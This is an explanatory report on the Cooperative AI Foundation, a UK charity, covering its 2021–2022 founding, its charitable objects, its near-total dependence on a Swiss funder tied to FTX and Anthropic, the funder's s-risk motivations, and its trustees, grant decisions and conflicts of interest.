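# The Cooperative AI Foundation: Founding, Funding and Governance

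## How the Foundation was set up, 2021 to 2022

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds and carries out research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It awards research grants and PhD fellowships, runs a summer school for newcomers to the field and a retreat for senior researchers, organises contests and takes part in consultations on AI regulation. In 2024 it had six employees on average and spent £1.73 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, according to its blog. It appointed its first chief executive in September (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

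Cooperative AI is the research field that studies and develops "cooperative intelligence" in AI systems. The Foundation's governing document defines cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or with humans. The field deals with problems where several parties could all end up better off but cannot easily get there. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from traffic. Car A wants to cross several busy lanes. Car B may be willing to make space, but only if A commits to moving along rather than staying in B's lane. The exchange works if A can make a promise that B has reason to believe. Sharper cameras and better route planning would not provide such a promise, and if either car drives itself, somebody has to work out what the promise would consist of.

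### The 2020 paper and workshop

The Foundation grew out of that paper and an accompanying workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They date their first draft to August 2019. From June 2020 they circulated a statement of aims to possible co-organisers of the workshop, and they prepared the paper for it.

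Dafoe and colleagues start from the observation that AI researchers had mostly worked on making individual agents more intelligent. They propose working also on social intelligence, which they define as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively on the problems they face. They sort the necessary capabilities under four headings, and traffic illustrates each:

- Understanding: a self-driving car has to judge whether the pedestrian walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it.
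- Communication: it has to warn the vehicles behind about debris on the road, precisely and at once.
- Commitment: it has to make the kind of promise that car B was waiting for.
- Institutions: a whole population of drivers could gain from well-designed congestion pricing, which no single car can bring about.

The same headings apply to much larger problems, such as pandemic preparedness. Governments have to agree on a fair division of costs, tell each other honestly about outbreaks, keep their promises about medical supplies when a crisis tempts them not to, and build bodies to coordinate all this.

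Researchers had studied systems of several interacting agents for decades, so an obvious objection is that cooperative AI was not new. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this history and cite Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist who argued in 1997 for studying "mixed-motive" problems, in which the parties' interests overlap only in part. They reply that cooperative AI is "an independent bet about the productivity of specific kinds of conversations" between existing areas, rather than an umbrella term for them. They also wanted a precise scope, because they feared that the label would otherwise blur into "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. "Bet" seems the right word, since the paper makes a reasonable case that these groups of researchers should talk to each other more but could not yet show that this would produce results.

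The paper also discusses how research to make AI systems better at cooperating, which is the Foundation's purpose, could do harm. Sellers who cooperate to fix prices hurt their customers, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesise that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to be good on balance, and give three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain about evenly matched. Third, in both biological evolution and human history, larger cooperative structures seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones.

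They concede that the chess argument works best where coercion only transfers wealth between parties. For destructive threats they have to rely on deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example, which is much less reassuring. The hypothesis also depends on the gains being widely shared, which is not assured when a few companies build the most capable systems.

The workshop took place online on 12 December 2020. Its programme, *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (2020), by Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, opened with a talk on the paper and also covered topics well outside computer science. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished between reaching a good outcome under given rules and designing the rules. He thought it was fairly clear how AI could help with the first problem, but less clear how it could help with the second. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto,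 argued that human cooperation depends on rules that third parties enforce, and that AI agents will need training environments with similar rules and enforcement, including collective punishment for those who break the norms.

The nine organisers included four of the five people whom the Foundation named as prospective trustees five months later, and all six people who wrote the article announcing the Foundation.

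### The announcement of May 2021

That article was "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a commentary by Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, published in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. According to a summary from Larson's university, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (University of Waterloo, 2021), the six authors argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. They expected systems that interact quickly with each other and with humans to become far more common on roads, in financial markets and in security, and warned that systems that do this badly could disrupt relationships between people and fail to deliver their benefits. They therefore called for a science of cooperative AI that draws on psychology,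 law, history, economics and other fields. Rohin Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that most work on autonomous systems assumes a setting without other agents, whereas the six wanted researchers to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action.

Most of the case for a dedicated funder depends on a further claim, that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If AI systems became good at cooperating simply by becoming more capable in general, a charity devoted to the subject would have little to add.

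The Foundation's launch page described it as "a forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Foundation's mission was to support research that would make advanced AI systems better at cooperating, to the benefit of all humanity. The page listed five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. All except Donnelly had helped to organise the workshop.

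The $15 million was a promise of future funding, and the launch page and the funder both described it as a commitment. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls it a grant that established the Foundation, which suggests that the whole sum arrived at the start.

The funder's statement on the page gives the amount, endorses the mission, and describes the Center as a nonprofit that enables and coordinates research on how to "improve the quality of life of future generations". That phrase is general, but it also fits a particular school of thought, which two terms help explain.

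Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. If so, small changes in how the coming centuries go could matter more than large improvements today.

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. It differs from extinction risk because a future could be full of living beings and still be terrible for most of them. People who prioritize s-risks are usually longtermists, but they care more about preventing the worst futures than securing the best ones.

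The Center's statement is compatible with both outlooks, since better lives for future generations is a longtermist aim that people who want to prevent vast future suffering could also support. But the Center did not mention suffering, and someone who read only the launch page in 2021 would have had no reason to think of it.

### From company to charity

On 4 May 2021 the Foundation had a mission, a backer and a list of names, but it did not yet legally exist. Its founders incorporated it on 30 June 2021 as company number 13485176, according to *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation* from Companies House, the UK's register of companies. A week later they dropped "Ltd" from the name, which the law allows for certain nonprofit companies.

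They had chosen a company limited by guarantee, the usual form for larger British charities. It has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. Incorporation gave the Foundation a legal identity separate from the people behind it, so it could open a bank account, sign contracts and hire staff in its own name. It also gave the Foundation a board of trustees, the unpaid people legally responsible for a UK charity, who in this case are also the company's directors. Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a copy of the charity's register entry, dates the appointments of Dafoe and Hadfield to the day of incorporation. All five people on the launch page became trustees, and the Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* still describes them as its "five founding trustees".

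The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered the Foundation as a charity on 12 December 2022 under number 1201294. This was about 19 months after the announcement in *Nature* and more than 17 months after incorporation.

Registration put the Foundation under the Commission's supervision and gave other funders and universities official confirmation that it was a charity. It also required the Foundation to use its money for its stated purposes and for the public benefit, and to publish accounts. The Foundation is small enough that company law alone would have excused it from an audit, but the trustees note in the 2023 accounts that the Charities Act 2011 requires one. According to the Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation*, the tax authority does not recognise the Foundation for Gift Aid, a scheme that lets charities reclaim tax on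 gifts from individual taxpayers. This hardly matters for the Foundation because it depends on a foreign nonprofit.

The filing history does not explain why the Foundation took 19 months to register as a charity. The company filed a new statement of its objects (the purposes that a charity may legally pursue) on 28 November 2022, shareholder-style resolutions on 6 December and new articles of association on 7 December. It was registered five days later. The Commission can ask applicants to reword their objects before it accepts them, so the Foundation was most likely still settling its constitution in late 2022. The filings do not show when it applied, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the regulator and how much to the Foundation.

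On 1 July 2022, more than a year after the pledge, the Foundation had total funds of £126,704. In the following six months, during which it became a charity, it recorded £2.42 million in grant income. Most of that had not yet reached its bank account. At the end of December it held £201,436 in cash and £2.26 million in prepayments and accrued income (income that an organisation has earned but not received). The accounts do not show why. The funder may have held back the larger payments until the Foundation was a registered charity, or the Foundation may not have needed the money yet, since it had three employees and spent £91,509 in that half-year.

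The Foundation lists seven online seminars between January and May 2022. Vincent Conitzer, another of the workshop's organisers, gave the first, on why AI agents may cooperate better if they do not resemble humans. The Foundation's list of grants gives 2021 as the date of its first award, which went to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

### What the charity may do

The constitution the Foundation settled in late 2022 has two charitable objects. One is to advance education and research for the public benefit, particularly research into AI "with a focus on cooperative intelligence", and to spread the useful results. The other is to protect public health and safety by encouraging the safe "use, development and regulation of AI systems".

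The research object closely follows the mission on the launch page but is somewhat broader, since it covers AI "and related fields" and its focus on cooperation is explicitly not exclusive. The public-safety object goes further than anything in the announcement. It does not mention cooperation, so as written it would allow the Foundation to work on the safety of a single AI system that never interacts with another. Neither object mentions future generations or suffering. The trustees are legally bound to these two purposes, regardless of the funder's reasons for giving.

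The word "regulation" in the Foundation's objects makes room for policy work. In English law a charity cannot exist for a political purpose, such as changing a particular law, but it may campaign on law and policy where this serves its charitable objects. With the research object alone, the Foundation could have published its findings and sent them to officials, but pressing for particular rules would have been more awkward, because an educational charity is supposed to inform people in a reasonably balanced way. Because its purposes include safe regulation, it can argue for specific measures much more directly.

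The Foundation did so in 2024, when it joined the consultation on the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU AI Act. It argued that the Code should include multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact and which testing each system alone can miss. The Foundation says later drafts included most of the additions it had proposed to the list of risks. Even so, the trustees have treated public safety as the more distant of the two purposes. Their reports for 2023 and 2024 both describe the year's goals as contributing directly to research and education, but only laying the foundations for protecting the public.

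## The funder, its ties to the s-risk community, and what it has paid

Nearly all of the Foundation's money has come from one Swiss nonprofit, which has had three names. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the edit history of its EA Forum entry. It became Macroscopic Ventures at some point between January 2024 and July 2025. The EA Forum entry still used the name Polaris Ventures on 19 December 2023, as did the Foundation's accounts for 2023, which it cannot have completed before January 2024. The Foundation's accounts for 2024, which Gillian Hadfield signed on 29 July 2025, use the name Macroscopic Ventures.

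In its first years the funder gave grants in AI, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, peace and conflict studies, and cause prioritization (research into which problems most deserve money and attention). Its current aims are more practical. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, gives them as follows:

- reducing existential risks from conflict, with cooperative AI as the example of how to do so
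- preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, for instance through controls on computing power
- improving the welfare of AI systems themselves

The funder's own profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, also lists animal welfare and AI policy. In autumn 2026 the funder worked with Astralis Foundation on a call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

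The funder gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. The figure of "up to $100M annually" in its profile includes investments, so it is not a measure of charitable giving.

### FTX tokens and Anthropic shares

The EA Forum editors, whose references include the funder's own transparency page, put the funder's assets at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in forms that were hard to sell quickly. By July 2022 they had fallen to about $200 million. The $15 million that the funder promised the Foundation in early May 2021 was about a third of its late 2020 assets, but only about 4% of its assets in late May 2021.

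Some of this wealth came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. *The Wall Street Journal*'s bankruptcy news service, WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, reported the connection in early 2023, and the American Bankruptcy Institute summarised the report in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the Swiss nonprofit, was an early employee of Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. Donnelly was later one of the Foundation's founding trustees.

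FTX let early employees buy its own digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of salary as 11.2 million of these tokens and had FTX send them to the nonprofit as a grant. At the opening price, the tokens were worth $11.2 million, 20 times the salary Donnelly gave up. The nonprofit made millions of dollars by selling tokens while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

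Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that the tokens were unpaid wages, not FTX's funds, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct, according to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a note from Halperin's law firm, Mintz. Ownership matters because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away before it failed. In any case, the funder lost access to about $30 million that was stuck on FTX, out of total assets of about $150 million at that point, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that relayed the *Journal*'s report.

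It is unclear how much of the $550 million peak was FTT. The token's price rose steeply between late 2020 and September 2021, so any tokens the nonprofit had kept could explain much of the increase, but this is a guess.

The funder also invested early in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic named the Center for Emerging Risk Research as an investor in its Series A round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and again in its Series B round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then FTX's chief executive. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the funder has kept its stake, it is probably much richer than it was in 2023, though neither of Anthropic's funding announcements gives the size of the stake.

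### Why people worried about s-risks fund cooperative AI

The funder's public profile does not mention s-risks, but a fair amount of indirect evidence suggests that it belongs to that community. It has made grants to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. The two organisations seem to have been close early on, since the figure of $45 million for the funder's assets in late 2020 comes from the Center's own annual review. The funder now focuses on AI conflict, malevolent actors and the welfare of artificial minds. These are all standard concerns for people who want to prevent suffering on a vast scale, although each has supporters with other motives.

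The closest link to the Foundation is a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2020, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. ("Transformative" AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The Center was therefore studying cooperation between AI systems before the Foundation existed, and the agenda still influences its priorities, according to its research page. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the agenda, joined the Foundation's board in June 2025.

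The reasoning behind this interest begins with the fact that conflict is wasteful. Suppose two AI systems, acting for different states, are disputing something worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A fight is then worth 50 minus 20, or 30, to each side on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30.

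Wars happen even though such deals nearly always exist. James Fearon, the political scientist who spoke at the 2020 workshop, is known for two explanations. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. The second is that a side that wants to make a promise may have no way to make it believable. Neither problem goes away when the parties become more intelligent. Two very capable systems could still bluff, misjudge each other and end up in a fight that neither wanted.

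For someone whose priority is preventing suffering, threats are the most worrying part of this. A system seeking a concession will threaten whatever the other side most wants to avoid. If the other side cares about suffering, the most effective threat may be to cause a great deal of it, perhaps by creating large numbers of digital minds, if such minds are possible. The system would usually prefer getting the concession to carrying out the threat. But if the target doesn't believe the threat, or has resolved never to give in, the system may carry it out to protect its reputation. If the system controls enough resources, a single failed negotiation could be an s-risk.

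The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make such failures less harmful. Its 2026 agenda is about "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how systems negotiate that leave every party at least as well off, however the negotiation would otherwise have gone. For example, the owners of an AI system might build it to react to the loss of some worthless object exactly as it would react to the harm they really fear. An opponent could then threaten the object and expect the same concession as before. If the talks broke down, only the object would be lost. The hard part is convincing the opponent that the system will really react this way, since otherwise the opponent will go back to threatening the real harm.

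All of this is speculative. It assumes that several AI systems will be powerful at the same time, since a single dominant system would have no other system to bargain with, and that they will control more resources than any government does today. Even someone who accepts these assumptions could doubt that general research on cooperation is the right response. Dafoe and colleagues argued that gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm, but their argument was weakest on destructive threats, the main concern of people worried about s-risks. A funder with this priority seems to have more reason to fund narrow work on threats and commitment than better teamwork among AI agents.

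The funder has supported both s-risk research and the broader field of cooperative AI. It gave to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and in September 2021 it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI under Vincent Conitzer. That group also received the Foundation's first grant. One plausible reason to fund the broader field is that it attracts established academics who would never join a project on s-risks, and some of their results on bargaining and commitment will be useful for s-risk work.

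People who have never heard of s-risks can support the same research for their own reasons. The Foundation's trustees make a general case for it. In the 2024 accounts, they attribute agriculture, medicine and infrastructure to cooperation, and war and climate change to its failure. A year earlier, they wrote that better tools for coordination could help people solve many of their biggest problems. Someone who mainly fears human extinction would want to prevent wars between states armed with AI. A company doesn't need a view about the far future to want its purchasing software to get fair deals from other companies' software.

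People with these motives would support much of the same work but rank it differently. A study of extortion between AI systems might be the best project on offer for a funder worried about s-risks and a minor one for the company. The overlap is a good reason for such different people to sit on one board, but it doesn't determine which applications they should approve.

### What the Foundation has received

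The funder has paid in instalments. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees report an instalment of £1,948,409 from a four-year commitment of £8.95 million by Polaris Ventures. In the 2024 accounts, they report an instalment of $3.0 million from a four-year commitment of $11.4 million by Macroscopic Ventures. The two totals are the same at about $1.27 to the pound, the exchange rate at the end of 2023. The $3.0 million is almost exactly what the Foundation recorded as grant income for 2024.

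| Period | Grant income | Total income | Grants as share of income | Spending | Funds at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | £2,423,943 | 100% | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | £1,970,726 | 98.9% | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,360,012 | £2,368,177 | 99.7% | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

The funder provided about 99% of the Foundation's income in 2023 and nearly 100% in 2024. The remainder was £22,317 in 2023 and £8,165 in 2024, mostly funding for events. The trustees do not name the source of the grant income for late 2022, but the funder is by far the most likely source.

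They also do not explain how the $11.4 million relates to the $15 million announced in 2021. The simplest explanation is that $11.4 million remained from the original sum after the first $3.6 million. The grant income from late 2022, worth about $2.9 million, would account for most of that $3.6 million. If so, the four years run from 2023 to 2026, and about £4.6 million was still to come after 2024.

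But the $11.4 million could also be a new commitment that replaced the old one, with 2022 as its first year. That would leave about £2.2 million, all of it for 2025. The figures don't show which reading is correct, because both imply yearly payments of a little over £2 million from 2025 on. The Foundation's prospects are quite different under each, since the commitment ended in 2025 on this reading and ends in December 2026 on the other.

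The EA Forum entry on the Foundation wrongly calls the $15 million an "endowment", which is capital that a charity keeps and invests to live on the returns. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows endowment income of £0 for every year from 2022 to 2024. A true endowment of $15 million with a 4% return would give the Foundation $600,000 a year indefinitely, whatever the donor later thought of its work, but that is only about a quarter of what it spent in 2024. With tranches it can spend much more each year, but it will need a new commitment when the old one runs out.

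The Foundation held £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. Its policy is to hold at least three months of general operating costs, or about £150,000, so it had 18 times the minimum. The trustees describe the reserves as "way in excess" of the policy. The minimum is not very demanding, because it does not cover research grants, which are the largest part of the spending. A year earlier the trustees had put the minimum at £25,000, although the Foundation's costs apart from grants came to more than £130,000 a quarter in 2023.

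The cash in the bank was higher still, at £3.96 million. The Foundation also had £1.29 million in short-term liabilities, probably mostly grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It kept all its cash in accounts that earned no interest, while the Bank of England's base rate never fell below 4.75%. Even at 4%, the average balance in 2024 would have earned about £150,000. That seems like an oversight for a charity with almost no other income of its own.

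The Charity Commission's figures stop at 2024. The Foundation's accounts for 2025 were due by 31 October 2026 and should show how much of the commitment was left.

### Depending on one funder

This arrangement has substantial advantages. All of the money is unrestricted, so the trustees can spend it on anything within the Foundation's charitable objects without the funder's approval for each project. A commitment of several years also suits research, because a doctoral student needs to know that the money will last until the thesis is finished. And the Foundation has hardly had to look for money. The Charity Commission lists no spending on fundraising in any of the three years, whereas many charities of this size employ someone to write applications and report to a dozen donors.

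The drawback is that the Foundation depends on the funder far more than the reverse. If the 2025 tranche was about as large as the 2024 one, it made up roughly a tenth of the funder's grants that year but almost all of the Foundation's income. A donor in this position can have influence without attaching conditions, because staff and trustees can work out for themselves which projects would make a renewal more likely. Such influence is hard to detect from outside and would not show up in accounts.

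The funder's Anthropic shares add a more specific conflict of interest. In 2024 the Foundation tried to influence the EU code meant for companies like Anthropic, while its funder stood to gain if Anthropic did well. There is no sign that this affected the Foundation's position, and the additions it wanted would have meant more work for such companies. Still, the conflict would matter much less if the funder provided a third of the Foundation's income instead of 99%.

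The evidence so far that the funding will continue is fairly reassuring. The funder's assets fell by almost three quarters between September 2021 and early 2023, and part of what was left was stuck in a bankrupt exchange, yet the Foundation still recorded a tranche of nearly £2 million for 2023. A change in the funder's priorities now seems a bigger danger than a shortage of money. The funder has taken on AI policy, AI welfare and the role of middle powers, and cooperative AI has to compete with these for support.

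The trustees said in their plans for 2024, and again in the strategy set out in that year's accounts, that they wanted to interest other funders in the field, but the funder's share of income rose slightly in the meantime. The $10 million call of June 2026 brought in other organisations, but their money may not pay for the Foundation's own staff and running costs, which it would find hardest to cover if the funder left.

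## Trustees, staff and who decides

If the funder left, the trustees would have to find other money or decide what to cut. The same five people made up the board for more than three and a half years. Allan Dafoe, who chaired it until 2025, led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford when the founders were planning the Foundation. Gillian Hadfield was a law professor at the University of Toronto. Dario Amodei had recently left OpenAI and was about to launch Anthropic. Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Ruairi Donnelly had co-founded the funder.

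All five were probably directors from the first day, since Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)* lists no director appointments between incorporation in June 2021 and November 2023.

In the 2023 accounts, the trustees wrote that they had no process for inducting and training trustees because the founders still made up the whole board. They planned to recruit new members in 2024 and to have an induction ready before anyone started, but they had done neither by the end of that year. They repeated the plan in the 2024 accounts with the year changed to 2025. When Hadfield signed those accounts on 29 July 2025, two new trustees had already been on the board for several weeks. Perhaps nobody had updated the text; otherwise, the two joined without the planned induction.

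### The changes of 2025

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Dario Amodei resigns |
| 15 May 2025 | Gillian Hadfield succeeds Allan Dafoe as chair; Audrey Tang joins |
| 6 June 2025 | Ruairi Donnelly resigns; Jesse Clifton joins |
| 2 October 2025 | Thore Graepel joins |
| Between November 2025 and May 2026 | Eric Horvitz leaves |

Dafoe gave up the chair but stayed on the board. Horvitz's exact leaving date is unclear. Companies House data from November 2025 still listed Horvitz as a director, but the register entry that Open Charities copied in May 2026 did not. The Foundation's website listed Horvitz for longer, but by November 2026 its list of trustees matched the register: Hadfield, Dafoe, Tang, Clifton and Graepel.

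Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, from 2016 to 2024, and is now its cyber ambassador. In *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (2025), David Norman and Lewis Hammond, who ran the Foundation together at the time, pointed to Tang's part in building Join, a Taiwanese government website for public participation. Join led to better access to tax software and to changes in the rules on cancer treatment. They hoped Tang would help connect the Foundation's academic research to practical uses. The trustees had also said they wanted to look into AI for democratic participation, Tang's specialty.

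Norman and Hammond (2025) noted in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* that Graepel, a co-author of the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary, had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", meaning the world after AI matches the full range of human abilities. He also holds a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London.

Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and joined on the day Donnelly resigned. This looks like one representative of the funder replacing another, but the accounts describe the trustees only as "elected and co-opted" under the governing document and don't mention a seat reserved for the funder.

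The Foundation does not seem to have published a reason for any of the departures or for the change of chair. The 2024 accounts give only the dates, and no post on the Foundation's blog is about a trustee leaving. The Foundation published posts welcoming Tang and Graepel but not Clifton, perhaps only because Tang and Graepel are better known. But the Foundation has a single large donor, and Clifton was that donor's employee, so Clifton's appointment most needed explaining.

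### How the Foundation makes decisions

The trustees set the overall strategy, appoint the executive team and set their salaries, approve the main policies, and decide on any spending above £200,000. They leave the rest to the executive team, which in both sets of accounts consisted of the managing director and the research director.

Staff and outside experts review grant applications, and a Grantmaking Committee, which includes external advisers, recommends which to approve. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees made the final decision on grants above £200,000 and the executive team on smaller ones. In the 2024 accounts, the threshold was £50,000. The trustees gave no reason for lowering it, which they must have done between June 2024, when Dafoe signed the 2023 accounts, and July 2025, when Hadfield signed the 2024 accounts.

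The effect is easiest to see by applying both limits to the grants to institutions in the accounts:

| Year | Grants to institutions | Share above £200,000 | Share above £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £1,801,577 | 55% | 100% |
| 2024 | £750,096 | 68% | 98% |

The percentages are approximate, because the accounts give one total per institution and some projects were shared between two universities. Even so, the new limit would clearly have reduced the share of this money that the two executives could award by themselves, from a third or more to almost none. Under the new limit, they would have made the final decision on three small payments in 2024, the largest of them £14,533.

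PhD fellowships are an exception. The Foundation recorded £278,142 for them in 2024, or about £35,000 for each of the eight fully funded fellows. Each award is therefore small enough for the executive team to approve, although the whole programme exceeds the £200,000 limit for other spending.

Under the lower limit, the executive team needs the board's approval to give £60,000 to a university, but it can still spend £150,000 on an event without asking.

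The trustees probably have less influence over who gets money than their formal power over grants suggests. In 2024 the Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three. Five busy volunteers cannot have read hundreds of research proposals closely, so the staff, reviewers and committee must do nearly all the sifting. A trustee can block a proposal at the end but would rarely see one the staff rejected early on. The accounts do not name the committee's members, so unsuccessful applicants cannot tell who advised on their proposals.

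### From joint leadership to a chief executive

The Foundation's chief operating officer left in May 2023, and the trustees used the vacancy to reorganise the leadership. Lewis Hammond, until then acting executive director, became research director, and David Norman started as managing director in November. They led the Foundation jointly, working with the board on strategy and budgets, managing the finances and risks, and representing it in public. Hammond is also a doctoral candidate at Oxford and an affiliate of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose president is Dafoe.

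This arrangement lasted at least two years. Norman was still managing director on 30 October 2025, when the post about Graepel appeared, but by May 2026 the Foundation's website described Norman as a former managing director, without giving a reason for the departure or naming a successor. Hammond presumably led the staff alone for at least the next five months.

In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would become its first chief executive in October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. As its strategy principal, she spent two years working with its executives while its staff grew from dozens to hundreds. Earlier she worked on road safety in East Africa, helped launch a cybersecurity programme worth more than $100 million in New York City and co-founded Second Day, a nonprofit that helps people find careers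 in the social sector. According to Fernández Ashman, she studied cultural studies and economic development, then public policy and business.

The trustees chose someone who builds organisations over a researcher in the field, which makes sense if they expect the Foundation to grow. Hadfield said this was the moment for it to "accelerate and scale its efforts". Hammond remains research director. It is unclear from the announcement how the two will divide the work, or whether Hammond now reports to Goebelbecker. This matters for grants because the rules in the 2024 accounts were written for an executive team of two equals.

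The Foundation's staff had already grown from an average of three employees in the second half of 2022 to five in 2023 and six in 2024. In November 2026 its website listed nine people, not yet including Goebelbecker. Four of the nine had research roles, and others worked on policy, communications, operations and grant programmes. The trustees had named three key managers in the 2023 accounts, and two of them were still there, Hammond and the people and operations manager, Michelle Virgo.

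Staff costs rose from £165,473 in 2023 to £381,545 in 2024, partly because 2024 was the first full year with a managing director. One employee earned between £90,001 and £100,000 in 2024, whereas nobody had earned more than £60,000 in 2023.

### Ties to the funder and to AI companies

At the end of 2023, four of the five trustees had close ties to the funder or a company developing AI. Donnelly had co-founded the funder, Amodei ran Anthropic, Horvitz worked at Microsoft and Dafoe had moved to DeepMind. By November 2026, the number had fallen to three. Clifton was at the funder, and Dafoe and Graepel were at Google DeepMind. The other two trustees are Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Tang.

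Fewer trustees have company ties than before, but those ties are more concentrated. The trustees with company ties in 2023 came from three companies that compete with each other, so each would have had good reason to object if the Foundation favoured another company. Now a single company employs two of the five trustees. That company is also a partner in the $10 million funding call of June 2026, which Google's philanthropic arm supports too.

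English law requires trustees to act in the charity's interests, whoever employs them. A trustee with a conflict should declare it and will usually have to stay out of the decision, which is a practical problem on a board of five. If Dafoe and Graepel both stepped aside from a decision about Google DeepMind, three trustees would remain, one of them from the funder. If the funder also had an interest in the decision, only Hadfield and Tang would be left. Two or three more trustees without such ties would make conflicts much easier to manage.

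Clifton's position is the most delicate because the Foundation needs money from Macroscopic Ventures, Clifton's employer. When the Foundation asks for a new commitment, Clifton will have a duty to it as a trustee while working for the organisation that decides on the request. It is not known whether Clifton handles the Foundation's grant at Macroscopic Ventures. Clifton is also a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Macroscopic Ventures has supported too. None of the grants the Foundation listed up to December 2024 went to the Center.

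Donors often put someone on the boards of charities they support. This can help the Foundation learn early what its funder thinks, and the funder can see how its money is being used without relying on annual reports. Clifton also wrote a research agenda on conflict between AI systems and would be a plausible trustee even without the job at Macroscopic Ventures. But the other trustees and the staff may defer to Clifton on questions where they would otherwise have disagreed, such as how much to spend on the funder's favourite topics.

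### Advisers who received grants

The Foundation's website lists seven advisers, all AI researchers. Three of them led projects that appear in the Foundation's list of grants:

- Vincent Conitzer received $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, from 2021.
- Jakob Foerster, with a colleague, received £166,370 for a research group at Oxford, also from 2021.
- Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington shared $450,000 with Sergey Levine of Berkeley, from 2023.

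This is less troubling because all three grants began before 2024, the year the Foundation planned to give its advisers official roles. It seems to have recruited advisers from people it had already funded. It had informal advisers before then, but there is no evidence that any of the three influenced their own grant.

Later grants to advisers' colleagues are harder to assess. In 2024 the University of Washington received another grant, of $293,574, for a project led by Max Kleiman-Weiner. Nothing suggests that Jaques had any part in that decision, but outsiders cannot check because the Foundation does not publish the committee's membership. Of the trustees' own universities, Toronto and Johns Hopkins have no grants on the list, and University College London has only one, of £10,000, from two years before Graepel joined the board.

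### Safeguards

None of the trustees received pay or benefits or claimed expenses in 2023 or 2024. The Charity Commission lists the Foundation as having one policy on trustees' conflicts of interest and another on conflicting interests in general, but does not publish their contents.

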